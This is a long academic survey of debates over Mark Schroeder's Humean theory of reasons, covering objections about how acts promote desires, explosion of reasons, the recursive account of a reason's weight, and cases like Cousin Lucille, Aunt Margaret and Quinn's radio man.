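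Even if the hypothesis were true, it might not give objectivists what they want. Evers distinguishes the claim that moral reasons do not depend on any particular desire from the claim that they do not depend on what people desire at all. Hypotheticalism can at best establish the first claim. Suppose Liz wants only coffee. Her reason not to torture a child would then exist because refraining had some chance of helping her get coffee. Schroeder can point out that her desire for coffee is not itself her reason. Her reason could be that torture is wrong, and the desire would only be a background condition. But an objectivist can still object that coffee has nothing to do with why the wrongness of torture is a reason for her to refrain.

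### The explosion objection

McPherson argues in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism* that if promotion is weak enough to give everyone a reason to help Katie, it will also give everyone reasons to do almost anything else.

He begins with a counterpart to Mary's case. Suppose you are looking for your keys, which are in the kitchen, and you falsely believe that Amy has them. If you also falsely believe that Amy is in the kitchen, you will go there to find her and come across the keys. If you correctly believe that she is far away, you may never look there. The second mistake makes up for the first. So if Mary has a reason to believe truths because a mistake might somehow leave her without the shoes, she also has a reason to believe falsehoods, because a true belief might somehow do the same.

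The same problem arises for actions. In the book, Schroeder suggests that if you want to get home on time, you have a reason to do anything that has "some chance" of getting you there. But almost anything has some chance. Scratching your ear, running in the opposite direction and trying to drive off a cliff could each get you home on time through some possible sequence of events. The problem remains whichever kind of chance is meant. If chances are degrees of confidence, then on a standard view we should give zero only to logical falsehoods. If they are objective features of the world, then according to physics there is a minute chance that a quantum miracle will carry you home whatever you do.

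McPherson calls the threatened result "explosion", in which every consideration gives every agent a reason to perform every act. He notes that his argument so far shows only that every act might promote every desire. On Schroeder's definition, a fact is a reason only if it also helps explain why the act promotes the desire. Perhaps Katie's need explains why helping her would promote Mary's desire for shoes, but not why harming her would. McPherson conjectures that no account of explanation will support this distinction. He thinks that if Katie's need can explain why helping her promotes some desire of every possible agent, it can also explain why harming her does.

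He concludes that Schroeder needs accounts of promotion and explanation that meet three conditions:

- **Selectivity.** They have to produce some universal reasons from people's varied desires without producing reasons for everyone to do everything. The variety of possible desires first made it hard to see how a Humean could explain any universal reasons. Once promotion is very weak, the same variety makes it hard to see how she could exclude any.
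- **Intelligibility.** They have to make sense as accounts of how a fact must be related to a desire in order to be a reason. McPherson thinks that the plausible accounts of promotion are either too strict to give universal reasons or weak enough to threaten explosion.
- **Fit with common morality.** The universal reasons they produce have to be roughly the ones that people ordinarily accept, such as reasons to help and not to torture.

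McPherson thinks the last condition is especially difficult to meet, because promotion and explanation are neutral about what people want and do, whereas moral reasons favour particular kinds of action. He says that expecting a weaker version of a neutral relation to pick out just these actions "looks like wishful thinking".

Willoughby adds that, for belief, solving this kind of problem may make the weak reasons unnecessary. If a well-supported belief always has some chance of being useful, so does a badly supported one. Yet people recognise a reason only in the first case. The chance of being useful can't explain this difference, so a theorist has to find some other feature that makes well-supported beliefs special. That feature may be enough on its own to answer the original objection.

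### What an act has to be better than

The explosion argument relies on the phrase "some chance", but the official definition of promotion in Schroeder's book is stricter. An act promotes p if it makes p more likely than p would have been if the agent had done nothing. In symbols, X's doing A promotes p when

P(p | X does A) > P(p | X does nothing).

The example of the three routes does not distinguish these accounts. If you do nothing, you stay at work and have no chance of being home by six, so any chance is an improvement. But suppose that staying at work would give you a ten per cent chance of being home by six, because a colleague sometimes gives people lifts. Taking Compromise, with its one per cent chance, would then make success less likely, so it would not promote your desire on the official definition, even though it has some chance of getting you home by six.

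The stricter account blocks much of the explosion of reasons. Driving off a cliff, for example, makes you less likely to get home than doing nothing does, even though a miracle could get you there. The account also helps with the keys example, because true beliefs presumably lead people to what they want more often than false ones do.

The stricter account also makes universal reasons harder to find, which is a problem for Schroeder. Evers doubts that it supports even Mary's reason to believe an abstract truth of metaphysics, because believing it may be no more likely to get her the shoes than not believing it. This may be too pessimistic, if true beliefs are generally even slightly more useful. His doubts about Katie are harder to answer. Most desires, such as wanting an ice cream or wanting to visit one's parents, have so little to do with Katie that helping her is no more likely to satisfy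 them than doing something else. Helping her may even make that less likely, since it takes time and money that could have gone towards the ice cream.

The meaning of "doing nothing" is also unclear. Evers points out that if it means sitting completely still, nobody ever has a reason to sit completely still, because sitting still cannot make anything more likely than sitting still does. If it means carrying on with what one was already doing, nobody ever has a reason to carry on.

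Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, give a counterexample to Schroeder's account of promoting a desire. Austin wants something to happen, and Black has arranged matters so that it will happen if and only if Austin does nothing. Austin clearly has a reason to do nothing. But on Schroeder's account, an action promotes a desire only if it makes the desired outcome more likely than doing nothing would. Doing nothing cannot meet that condition, so the account implies that Austin has no such reason.

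The obvious repair is to compare an act with whatever the agent would have done otherwise, as Stephen Finlay does. Doing nothing then promotes Austin's desire, because anything else he did would have prevented the outcome. But Behrends and DiPaolo describe Debbie, who has three buttons in front of her. Buttons A and B are each certain to give her what she wants, and button C is certain not to. She pushes A, but would otherwise have pushed B. Pushing A therefore makes success no more likely than it would otherwise have been, so on Finlay's account it does not promote her desire. Yet she surely has more reason to push A than C.

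DiPaolo and Behrends, in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, call the underlying problem the Baseline Question: when an act makes success more probable, more probable than what? *Probabilistic promotion revisited* examines three answers and concludes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of promotion in terms of probability. Behrends and DiPaolo had already suggested that promotion might not be a matter of probability.

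One answer is that an act promotes a desire if it serves that desire better than at least one alternative would. This gives Debbie a reason to push A and Austin a reason to do nothing. It might also give nearly everyone a reason to help Katie, since helping her usually serves a person's desires better than driving off a cliff would. But harming Katie usually serves them better than driving off a cliff would, so nearly everyone would also have a reason to harm her, and the explosion of reasons returns. Evers adds that if no baseline is uniquely correct, there may be no fact about whether a person has a given reason, only facts about whether she has it relative to a particular baseline.

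### Schroeder's reply

In his reply to McPherson and other critics, Schroeder accepts much of this. He admits that he wrote the book with "youthful optimism" and worried too little about whether his explanation of moral reasons was good enough, rather than just better than its rivals. He rejects McPherson's reading of promotion as "some chance", although he agrees that parts of the book suggest it. He is no longer sure that the official definition is right either. He needs an account weak enough to explain moral reasons but strong enough to avoid implying that everyone has a reason to do everything, and he says he doesn't know whether this can be done.

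Schroeder could not accept explosion and say the extra reasons are too slight to matter. On his theory of weight, universal reasons determine how much other reasons weigh, so if everyone had a reason to do everything, no reason would outweigh any other.

He also gives up the most ambitious form of the overdetermination hypothesis. He now agrees with another critic, Russ Shafer-Landau, that moral reasons do not need support from virtually every desire, as long as every agent has some desire that supports them. This brings him closer to Velleman, because both must make substantial claims about what it takes to be an agent.

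To make those claims easier to defend, Schroeder suggests that moral reasons may not apply to everyone who has reasons. Young children and some intelligent animals seem to have reasons for what they do, but they cannot appreciate moral reasons, and it is doubtful that these apply to them with full force. A Humean might therefore need to explain only why all moral agents have moral reasons. Moral agents may have more in common than agents in general, so the Humean could appeal to more shared features in the explanation.

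Schroeder sketches one way that different desires could support the same reason to act morally. When an act is morally required, other people have reasons to expect it and to blame those who fail to do it. The explanation would first show why moral agents all have reasons to expect this behaviour of one another, and then why each of them has a reason to live up to other people's legitimate expectations. To have that reason, a person needs only some social desire, such as a desire for love or esteem, or even just a desire not to be despised. Schroeder doubts that this could fully explain why people should act morally, and he hopes that it is one of several overlapping explanations.

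This is more definite than anything he says about Katie in the book, and it partly answers the complaint that promotion is too neutral to favour moral acts, because other people's expectations favour some kinds of action over others. But the account also has to show which expectations are legitimate without assuming the moral reasons it is meant to explain. And it does not help with Liz, who does not care about anyone's approval. If moral agents must have social desires, she may not be a moral agent, in which case the account does not give her the reason that the objectors were sure she had.

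### Restricting who counts as everyone

The book already contains two other less ambitious versions of the theory. The sentence "The fact that Katie needs help is a reason to help her" does not specify who has the reason. Schroeder takes it to mean that her need is a reason for all of us, and he thinks context determines who "we" are. In the most ambitious version of his theory, "we" are all possible agents. In a version he calls Aristotelian, "we" are all possible human beings, so an intelligent but diabolical Martian might have no reason to help Katie. In a version he calls crude relativism, "we" are only the people around here.

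McPherson thinks neither restriction helps enough. Possible human beings have such varied desires that a reason they all share is only slightly easier to explain than one all agents share. Restricting the claim to people around here makes the task easier, but McPherson finds this an arbitrary place to stop. A Humean who goes that far might as well treat each agent separately. She could then say that everyone shares a reason, but only in the absurd sense that one person shares it with herself.

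Schroeder replies that there is good reason not to go so far. He has argued on other grounds that when people say "there is a reason to do this", they are talking about a group that includes the speaker. He thinks this can explain why it is true in any context that if an act is wrong, there is a reason not to do it. A view on which each speaker refers only to herself could not explain this.

*Hypotheticalism and the objectivity of morality* also concludes that the theory does not make moral reasons universal enough, and that its problems push it towards a more modest kind of objectivity. How much universality is lost depends on how the theory restricts who has these reasons. Liz could presumably be human, so a defender of the Aristotelian version still has to find a desire that gives her a reason not to torture children. A crude relativist does not, if nobody like her lives around here. But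 if she moved here, the crude relativist would have to find such a desire, stop saying that everyone here has the reason, or decide that she is not one of us.

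## What makes a reason weighty if not the strength of a desire

Suppose Schroeder can find a desire of Liz's that refraining from torture would promote. Liz then has a reason to refrain, but it might be so weak that almost anything else she wants outweighs it. People who think murder is wrong usually think that everyone has a strong reason not to commit it, and Schroeder accepts that this reason has to be equally good for everyone. As Evers notes, Richard Joyce goes further and argues that moral reasons are, as part of their concept, weighty whatever the agent wants. If Joyce is right, a theory that gives everyone only weak reasons to act morally does not give them what people mean by moral reasons.

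### Proportionalism

Humeans usually assume that a reason is stronger when the desire behind it is stronger and when the act serves that desire better. Schroeder calls this proportionalism. It fits Ronnie's case well, since his reason to go to the party is stronger the more he loves dancing, and weaker if he could dance at many other places tonight.

A simple version of proportionalism multiplies the two factors:

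weight of reason = strength of desire × increase in the probability of satisfying it

If the desire to be home by six has a strength of 10 in the example of the three routes, your reason to take Timely, which is certain to get you home by then, has a weight of 10. Your reason to take Compromise has a weight of 5 if its chance of getting you home by six is fifty-fifty, and 0.1 if the chance is one per cent. To justify choosing Compromise over Timely, a desire for pretty scenery has to be stronger than 5 in the first case and stronger than 9.9 in the second.

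Now suppose that Liz wants coffee with a strength of 10, and that refraining from torture raises her chance of getting some by one in a million. Her reason to refrain has a weight of 0.00001. If torturing a child would certainly satisfy an idle curiosity of strength 1, her reason to do it has a weight of 1, which is a hundred thousand times as great. Finding more desires that refraining serves would hardly help, because even if their contributions added up, a thousand desires like the one for coffee would give a weight of only 0.01.

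Schroeder therefore has to reject proportionalism if he wants to explain strong moral reasons by small chances of satisfying unrelated desires. He then needs another account of what makes one reason weightier than another. He quotes Sarah Broadie, who argues that anyone who denies that degrees of desire make this difference has to explain what does. The challenge is pressing for Humeans who hope to explain reasons in non-normative terms, since they can hardly leave the weight of those reasons unexplained.

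### Weight as a matter of what one ought to do

Proportionalism might be a claim about which reasons are weighty or an analysis of what it is for a reason to be weighty. Answering Broadie's challenge requires an analysis, and Schroeder argues that proportionalism is the wrong kind of theory to provide one.

Schroeder starts from the idea that a weightier reason is, roughly, one that a person ought to place more weight on when deciding what to do, whether or not she does. Suppose Ronnie ought to place more weight on the dancing at the party than on the fact that the party will keep him out late. This "ought" seems to have the same meaning as the one in "Ronnie ought to go to the party", so a single analysis should cover both. But a reason's close relation to a strong desire could at best explain why Ronnie ought to place weight on it. It could not explain what it is for him to be required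 to go somewhere. Schroeder makes the same point about "good", since weighty reasons are good reasons, and an analysis of what makes them good should also apply to good knives and good people.

Schroeder proposes that what people ought to do explains the weight of reasons, that people's reasons explain what they ought to do, and that their desires explain their reasons. Desires ultimately explain all three, but a stronger desire need not produce a stronger reason.

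*Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (Shackel 2013) quotes the objection in Schroeder's book that proportionalism fails to explain why it is a truism that weightier reasons deserve more weight in deliberation. A proportionalist can accept that people ought to place more weight on weightier reasons without defining weight that way. Someone weighing parcels ought to write down a larger number for a heavier parcel, but that is not what makes the parcel heavy. Similarly, the strength of Ronnie's desire might make his reason weighty, and he ought to place more weight on it because he will otherwise decide badly. This explanation assumes that deciding well means following the balance of reasons, which a proportionalist also has to explain.

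### Tom Grabit and his brothers

Schroeder supports his view with an example about belief, adapted from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson. You see Tom Grabit come out of the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle gleefully. This gives you a fairly good reason to believe he stole it.

Now suppose that Tom has an identical twin, Tim. This is no evidence that Tom is innocent, since having a twin does not stop anyone from stealing. But what you saw is now a weaker reason to believe that Tom is the thief. It is still some reason, because you should place even less weight on it if there is also a third identical brother, Tam.

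Schroeder concludes that the existence of Tom's twin, Tim, is a reason to place less weight on another reason. Further facts can change how much weight that reason deserves. If the twins' mother, Mrs Grabit, said this morning that Tim is in Bangkok all week, you have a reason to place less weight on the fact that Tom has a twin, and your original evidence regains some of its weight. If she is a notorious liar, her remark counts for less, and the evidence weakens again.

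This could go on for a long time, but Schroeder thinks it eventually stops. If Tim really is in town, it no longer matters what his mother said. If you look more carefully and see film cameras pointing at Tom, and a director shouts "cut!", it doesn't matter how many brothers he has. Once no such considerations remain, you can work back through them to find how weighty your original reason is.

The example makes it plausible that a reason's weight changes along with the reasons for placing weight on it, but it is less clear which change explains the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, many philosophers recognise "attenuators", facts that make a reason weaker without being reasons themselves. For example, someone's need for help may be a weaker reason to help him if the need is his own fault. Tim's existence might also be an attenuator. It would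 then weaken your evidence, and that would be why you ought to place less weight on it.

### The recursive definition

In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder turns this idea into a definition. He does not treat weights as quantities, like pounds of flour, because some reasons may not be comparable and because it makes no sense to add Ronnie's reason to go to the party to Susan's reason to go to the lounge. Instead, he defines when one set of reasons is weightier than another. Set A is weightier than set B if either of these conditions holds:

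- **Base case.** A contains at least one reason and B is empty.
- **Recursive case.** The reasons of the right kind for giving A more weight than B, taken together, are weightier than those for giving B more weight than A.

Let A be someone's reasons to help Katie and B her reasons to stay at home. Since neither set is empty, the base case does not apply, so we compare her reasons to place more weight on A with her reasons to place more weight on B. If there are some for A and none for B, the base case applies and A is weightier than B. If there are some on both sides, we have to ask which of those reasons deserve more weight. Without the base case, the definition would be circular, because every weight would depend on some other weight.

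Schroeder's treatment of moral reasons depends on which reasons for placing weight on a reason are of "the right kind". He imagines Ryan, who can't stand Katie and so has plenty of reasons to place less weight on her need for help. To exclude these, Schroeder compares deliberation with chess. Some chess moves are incorrect because of reasons to follow the rules, which all players have because they are playing chess. In general, he thinks, the right kind of reasons for an activity are those that everyone doing it shares because they are doing it. Placing weight on reasons is part of deciding what to do, which every agent does. So only reasons shared by all agents can determine how much a reason weighs, and Ryan's dislike of Katie is irrelevant.

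If this works, Liz's reason not to torture can be as weighty as anyone else's. Her desire for coffee, and the one-in-a-million chance of satisfying it, explain only why she has the reason. Its weight depends on how much weight all deliberators have reason to place on it. Schroeder stresses, in reply to Russ Shafer-Landau, that this is different from how much weight they would all place on it, which in Liz's case may be none.

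Ronnie's case is now the harder one to explain. He still seems to have a stronger reason to go to the party if he loves dancing more, but how much he loves dancing is a fact about him alone. To respect this judgment, Schroeder needs a universal reason to place more weight on reasons that stronger desires support. He would then have to explain why this universal reason does not also weaken Liz's reason not to torture.

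### Whether universal reasons have to come first

McPherson points out that Schroeder's account of weight depends on the universal reasons he struggles to explain. If there were none, there would be no reasons of the right kind to place more weight on anything. Whenever Ronnie had reasons both to go to the party and to go to bed early, neither set would outweigh the other. The lack of universal reasons would therefore affect ordinary choices as well as moral ones.

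Too many universal reasons would be just as bad. If everyone had a reason to do everything, as in the explosion McPherson fears, everyone would have reasons to place more weight on each side of every comparison, so no set would be empty and the base case would never apply. Schroeder calls this the fundamental tension in his project. McPherson conjectures that a Humean will have to choose between hypotheticalism and universal reasons, and that giving up universal reasons means giving up this account of weight.

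Schroeder replies that he can give up more of his view than McPherson allows. He regards three ideas as essential: that a reason's weight is the weight it is correct to place on it, that the right kind of reasons determine what is correct, and that these reasons come from an activity. For convenience, he also assumed that all and only agents deliberate in the relevant sense. If the universal reasons turn out to apply only to human beings, or only to the people around here, he can adopt a narrower view of who counts as a deliberator.

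A narrower view of who counts as a deliberator makes the shared reasons easier to find, but it may leave out young children, who on Schroeder's revised view have reasons without being moral agents. A child's reason to avoid a hot stove presumably outweighs her reason to touch it. If only moral agents count as deliberators, it is unclear how the reasons they share could determine the weight of the child's reasons.

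### Personal reasons to place weight on a reason

Evers thinks some reasons to place weight on a reason are good even though not everyone shares them. Suppose he is choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and likes both. He had chocolate yesterday and enjoys variety, so he has an excellent reason to place more weight on his liking for vanilla. People who had vanilla yesterday, or who dislike variety, do not have this reason. On Schroeder's account, his reason should therefore be of the wrong kind, like Ryan's dislike of Katie.

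Schroeder could say that the desire for variety supports another reason to choose vanilla without changing the weight of the existing reasons. But Evers doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish reasons for or against an action from reasons to place more or less weight on other reasons. If Evers has an article to finish, that might be a reason not to go to the opera, or it might be a reason to place less weight on his reason to go. And if Schroeder can reclassify the desire for variety, it is unclear why Ryan's dislike of Katie could not also be reclassified, as a reason against helping her that counts in the comparison.

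The appeal to activities has a related problem. Someone choosing an ice cream is both deliberating and deliberating about ice cream. Everyone deliberating about ice cream may share some reasons that not everyone who deliberates has, so which reasons are of the right kind can depend on which description we use. Schroeder has to use the more general description to exclude Ryan's reasons, but Evers argues that it is too general to be of much use. Composing a song gives a composer reasons to consider how the tempo sounds and to ignore the state of his hair. It is much harder to say what deliberating alone gives anyone reason to favour, unless deliberation has a more definite aim.

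### Whether the comparisons come to an end

Even with plenty of universal reasons, the definition works only if the comparisons reach the base case. Shackel contrasts it with the usual definition of addition, which reduces 1 + 4 to the number after 1 + 3, then reduces 1 + 3 in the same way, and so on. Each step brings the calculation closer to 1 + 1, which the base case covers. Schroeder's recursive case replaces one comparison with another, but nothing guarantees that the new comparison is any closer to one with an empty set. If no comparison ever got there, any reason would outweigh an empty set, but none would outweigh another reason.

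Tom Grabit's case suggests that the relevant considerations run out. But Shackel points out that they have to run out on only one side. If both sides become empty at the same level, the comparison has no result. Schroeder also can't hold that one side always runs out first, because that would make any two sets of reasons comparable, and he wants to allow that some are not. He needs to show that the process ends in the right way whenever one reason clearly outweighs another.

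It is hard to check whether it does. The example of Mrs Grabit's lies is easy to understand, but after only two steps the definition requires reasons to place more weight on one set of reasons for placing weight than on another such set. Shackel doubts that people have reliable intuitions about reasons of this kind, or that a Humean could say which desires explain them.

Evers adds that a fact can weaken a reason without removing it. Suppose a neighbour says that Tom was at home when the book disappeared. Whether what you saw outweighs her word depends partly on how much Tim's existence weakens your evidence. The base case depends only on whether there are reasons on a side, not on how strong they are. Schroeder can look for further reasons at a higher level, but the same question may arise there. Evers concedes that it is hard to construct a simple example in which no further consideration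 settles the matter, so the objection shows a gap in the definition more clearly than it shows a wrong result.

As a referee for Shackel's paper, Schroeder agreed that the definition differs from a standard recursive one, but he remained confident that it captures the most important structural fact about weight, which he also finds in cases like Tom's. Shackel suggests that one might repair the definition by first comparing very small sets of reasons and then building up to larger ones. The result might then depend on the order in which one adds the reasons, and Shackel thinks a Humean would have to justify each new rule in terms consistent with the rest of the theory. Schroeder questions whether every adjustment would need a specifically Humean justification.

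### Weight and the question someone is deciding

Shackel's other main objection is that the correct weight to place on a reason depends on what one is deciding, whereas the reason's actual weight does not seem to. Suppose you have reasons to see a dentist and unrelated reasons to repot a plant. It is correct to place more weight on the dental reasons when deciding whether to see the dentist, and more on the plant reasons when deciding whether to repot the plant. If being weightier simply means deserving more weight in deliberation, then each set of reasons is weightier than the other, which is impossible.

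Schroeder's first statement of the idea avoids this by comparing only reasons for the same act. But he also holds that someone ought to do something when her reasons to do it outweigh her reasons not to, and those are not reasons for the same act. A natural repair is to compare all the reasons that bear on one question, such as whether to see the dentist. Even then, Shackel finds it hard to see what would make favouring one side correct. The reasons for going and for staying away usually rest on different desires, and Schroeder cannot appeal to the strength of those desires.

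Comparing different people's reasons also causes trouble. If Fred has a toothache and you do not, he has a stronger reason than you to see a dentist. But when you decide whether to go, you do not weigh Fred's reason against your own, so it is unclear how correct deliberation could make his reason weightier. This matters for morality, because the claim that everyone has an equally good reason not to murder makes the same kind of comparison. Schroeder might mean only that the reason should have the same place in everyone's deliberation, relative to their other reasons.

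### Reasons that nobody can deliberate about

Some reasons seem to have weight even though the person who has them could never place weight on them. In an example from Schroeder's book, Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. A surprise party is waiting for him at home, so he has a reason to go there. If he found out about the party, it would no longer be a surprise, and he would lose the reason.

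Risberg (2015) argues in *Weighting Surprise Parties* that cases like Nate's are a problem for Schroeder's account of weight. Nate's reason might be strong enough that he ought to go home, yet he cannot deliberate correctly by placing weight on the party, because the party would stop being a reason as soon as he knew about it. Risberg also considers the fact that a party is waiting and Nate does not know about it. Nate could never know this fact, because learning about the party would make the second part false.

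Schroeder could say that it is correct for Nate to place weight on these reasons even though he cannot. But chess rules do not work this way, since a correct move is one that a player can make. The reply would also weaken the connection between weight and deliberation that made the account attractive. Proportionalism avoids this problem. On that view, Nate's reason to go home is strong because he loves surprise parties and going home is very likely to give him one, whether or not he can think about that reason.

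### Keeping proportionalism

Rieder (2016), in *Why I'm still a proportionalist*, argues that Humeans should accept proportionalism. It is the intuitive view for people who think reasons come from desires, so they should give it up only if it has a serious problem or there is a better alternative. Rieder thinks Schroeder has shown neither. *In Defence of Proportionalism* (Evers 2012) also defends the thesis.

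The objections to the recursive definition support Rieder's claim that Schroeder has no better alternative. Whether proportionalism has a serious problem depends largely on what one expects of moral reasons. Proportionalists can say that everyone has a strong reason not to torture only if everyone has a strong desire that refraining is likely to serve. A remote chance of getting coffee is not enough. They must also accept that someone who wants above all to be a successful axe-murderer has reasons to stalk victims that are as strong as that desire.

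## Reasons that seem too trivial or too wicked to exist

Schroeder uses two imaginary relatives to present the too-many-reasons objection. One of them, Cousin Lucille, aspires to be an axe-murderer. To succeed, she has to stake out victims, sharpen her axe and practise her swing. Doing these things would promote what she wants, so a desire-based theory implies that she has reasons to do them. Most people would say that she has none.

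The other relative, Aunt Margaret, wants to recreate a scene from a home-furnishing catalogue on Mars. She would probably have to build her own spacecraft to get there. She would be crazy to start work on it in her back garden, and we would naturally say that she has no reason to.

Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, quote his verdict that this state gives him no reason to turn on radios, not even a weak one. Quinn was unsure whether to call the state a desire.

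### Immoral, pointless or hardly a desire

These cases support different complaints. Lucille has a desire, and stalking victims is a sensible way to satisfy it, but the complaint is that what she wants is immoral. Margaret's project would hurt nobody, but it seems pointless, or at least not worth a spacecraft. The radio man's behaviour is harmless and takes little effort. The complaint about him is that his state involves too little to give him a reason, and it would be much weaker if he enjoyed turning on radios or felt drawn to them.

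Schroeder finds it much clearer that staking out victims is not what Lucille ought to do, all things considered, than that she has no reason to do it. A Humean can accept the clearer judgment by saying that Lucille has a reason but that other reasons outweigh it. Proportionalists, who tie the weight of a reason to the strength of the desire behind it, cannot say this if she wants to be a murderer above all else. They seem committed to saying that she ought to stake out victims.

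Such desires are hard to exclude by definition. A Humean's definition of desire cannot mention reasons, because that would make the theory circular. As Schroeder sets out the objection, a definition that doesn't mention them will let in some desires that are immoral or irrational to pursue.

### Why universal reasons make the objection worse

If an act had to be necessary for satisfying a desire in order to promote it, mostly people with strange desires would have strange reasons. Schroeder needs a weaker condition because he wants desires as ordinary as Liz's desire for coffee to support a reason not to torture. Sobel's review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sums up the result as "reasons are cheap". Under a weak enough condition, ordinary people have strange reasons too. For example, a car contains some useful nutrients, so anyone who wants those nutrients has a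 reason to eat her car.

In *Slaves of the Passions? On Schroeder's New Humeanism*, Gregory (2011) shows that the same feature of Schroeder's theory produces both the reasons Schroeder wants and the ones he doesn't. Suppose Gregory wants to get to work comfortably and it might rain. Each friend with a car makes a dry journey more likely, so he has a reason to make friends. Murderers find it harder to make friends, so he also has a reason not to murder anyone. Almost everyone has some desire that friends could help satisfy, which suggests how everyone might have a reason not to murder.

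On Schroeder's definition, any fact that helps explain why an act promotes a desire is a reason for the act. Friends make Gregory's journey to work more comfortable partly because the insides of cars stay dry in the rain, and partly because the government maintains the road. Each of these facts would be a reason for him to make friends. If negative facts can be part of an explanation, the fact that cars don't generally contain mischievous rhinoceroses would be another. Bedke adds that laws of nature would often be reasons, since they help explain why actions have the effects they do.

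McPherson's explosion objection was that weak promotion gives people reasons to do too many things. Gregory objects that even when someone does have a reason to act, the theory counts too many facts as reasons for doing it. Schroeder could require a fact to explain more of the connection between the act and the desire, but then fewer facts could be reasons for people with very different desires, and it would be hard to find a desire that gives Liz a reason not to torture. If the requirement stays loose, it is hard to stop anyone's desires from supporting absurd reasons. Gregory doubts that any Humean theory can avoid both problems.

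### The reason to eat your car

Schroeder replies that people like Lucille and Margaret do have the reasons in question. He argues that we mistake very weak reasons for no reasons at all because of what people usually convey when they talk about reasons.

Someone who says that there is a reason for Margaret to build a spacecraft doesn't say what the reason is or how weighty it is. Each omission suggests that the reason is weighty. People usually discuss reasons in order to decide what to do, so a hearer assumes that any reason a speaker mentions is worth considering. But many reasons are not worth considering. If God listed all the pros and cons of an act, the list might be infinite, and only the top of it would deserve attention.

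The suggestion is stronger if the speaker doesn't name the reason. Schroeder appeals to Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. There is some weak reason to do a great many things, so saying that there is a reason to do something is hardly informative if the speaker has only a weak one in mind. In that case, she should at least say what it is. If she doesn't, the hearer assumes that it is a good one.

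If this is right, a claim about a very weak reason should sound less strange once the speaker names the reason, and less strange again once she says how weak it is. Schroeder tests this in three stages:

1. He says that you have a reason to eat your car. Both omissions suggest a weighty reason, so the claim should sound plainly false, and it does.
2. He explains that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. Now that he has named the reason, the claim should sound somewhat better, but still wrong, because you still take him to think that the iron is worth considering. To Schroeder it sounds "slightly less insane".
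3. He adds that this is about as poor as reasons get, and that you shouldn't even deliberate about eating your car. Nothing now suggests that the reason is weighty, so the claim should improve a second time. Schroeder thinks it does.

Margaret's case works in the same way. Her reason to build a spacecraft is that nobody else will help her get her furniture to Mars. Schroeder says this is at least the kind of thing that would be a reason to build one if anything were, though it may not seem to be a reason. The claim that she has a reason becomes easier to accept when he adds that it is a very poor one.

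Sobel finds the argument compelling if one grants its premises. But the third stage may not show that the original claim is true. By then Schroeder has said that you should give the iron no weight and should not even think about eating the car. The claim may sound better because he has withdrawn almost everything an opponent would dispute. Someone who thinks Lucille's wicked aim prevents her from having even a slight reason can still disagree at the third stage.

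The reply also fails to answer Gregory's objection. He argues that a fact must be relevant to an action before it even makes sense to ask how much it weighs, and that the state of the road is not relevant in this way to making friends. Repeating the three stages supports him. Suppose someone says that you have a reason to make friends, that the reason is that the government maintains the road to your office, and that it is a very poor reason. The last step hardly helps, because the reason's apparent weight was never the problem. Unlike the iron in the car, which is the kind of thing that could be a reason to eat it, the state of the road does not seem to be the kind of thing that could be a reason to make friends.

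### Why Lucille's reason should be weak

The pragmatic reply works only for weak reasons. Lucille wants to be a murderer more than anything else, and staking out victims is an effective way to become one, so Schroeder has to explain why her reason to stake them out is weak. In a passage of his book that Shackel quotes in *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons*, Schroeder acknowledges that his theory needs enough of an account of weight to make the reply work.

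On that account, the weight of Lucille's reason depends on how much weight all deliberators have reason to place on it. The obvious reasons to place little weight on it are moral ones, such as the harm to her victims. But these count only if everyone, including Lucille, shares them. Schroeder's explanation of why Lucille's reason is weak therefore depends on his explanation of why Liz has a reason not to torture.

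Margaret's case needs a different explanation, because furnishing Mars would harm nobody. Perhaps everyone has reasons to place little weight on extravagant projects that will probably fail. But many people devote their lives to unlikely projects that others admire, and Schroeder would have to explain why these people's reasons are not equally weak.

Sobel argues that Humeans cannot separate the weight of reasons from desire as sharply as Schroeder wants. He begins with how well an act promotes a desire. Suppose you have a 50 per cent chance of getting what you want if you do nothing. Act A would lower the chance to 49 per cent and act B would raise it to 51 per cent. On Schroeder's official definition, only B promotes your desire, so you have some reason to do B and none to do A, and therefore more reason to do B.

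Now suppose that doing nothing gives only a 10 per cent chance, while A and B still give 49 and 51 per cent. Both acts now promote your desire, so Schroeder's definition of promotion allows the reason for A to be weightier than the reason for B. Sobel finds this hard to believe, because what would happen if you did neither seems irrelevant to which act is better. If it is irrelevant, there is always a stronger reason for the more effective act, other things being equal, as proportionalists say.

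Sobel's argument about the strength of desires starts from preferences. A woman may want not to die and also want not to be tortured by waterboarding. If she can avoid only one, we need to know which she prefers to avoid in order to explain what she will do. Schroeder's account of desire concerns what seems important to people and what moves them, so Sobel thinks Schroeder should treat preferences as more basic than all-or-nothing desires. A Humean would then naturally say that people have more reason to pursue what they prefer. Lucille prefers being a murderer to everything else, so she would have most reason to pursue that.

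Schroeder can answer that weight is a normative matter. Sobel replies that whether someone has a reason is also a normative matter, yet Schroeder decides it only by what the person wants, without asking whether it is correct to want it. Schroeder needs to justify treating the two questions differently. As Sobel observes, Schroeder's theory gives people reasons to do almost anything, but their desires have very little effect on which reasons should outweigh others.

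### Narrowing what counts as a desire

Other Humeans could deny that some of these states are desires, a reply that is most promising for the radio man. In *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (2002), Copp and Sobel argue that Quinn's example leaves out too much for us to tell whether the man has a desire. Perhaps his arm shoots out whenever he passes a radio, much as people blink. They agree that he would then have no desire to turn on radios, because a desire normally involves more than a tendency to act. Someone who wants coffee ice cream also thinks about it, plans how to get some and notices when a shop sells it.

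On another description, the man does want to turn on radios but wishes he didn't. He may say that he has no desire to turn them on, as a former smoker may say that she has no desire for a cigarette, but this could mean only that he doesn't endorse the desire. If he does have the desire, a Humean has to grant that he has a reason to turn on radios, and his case becomes more like Margaret's.

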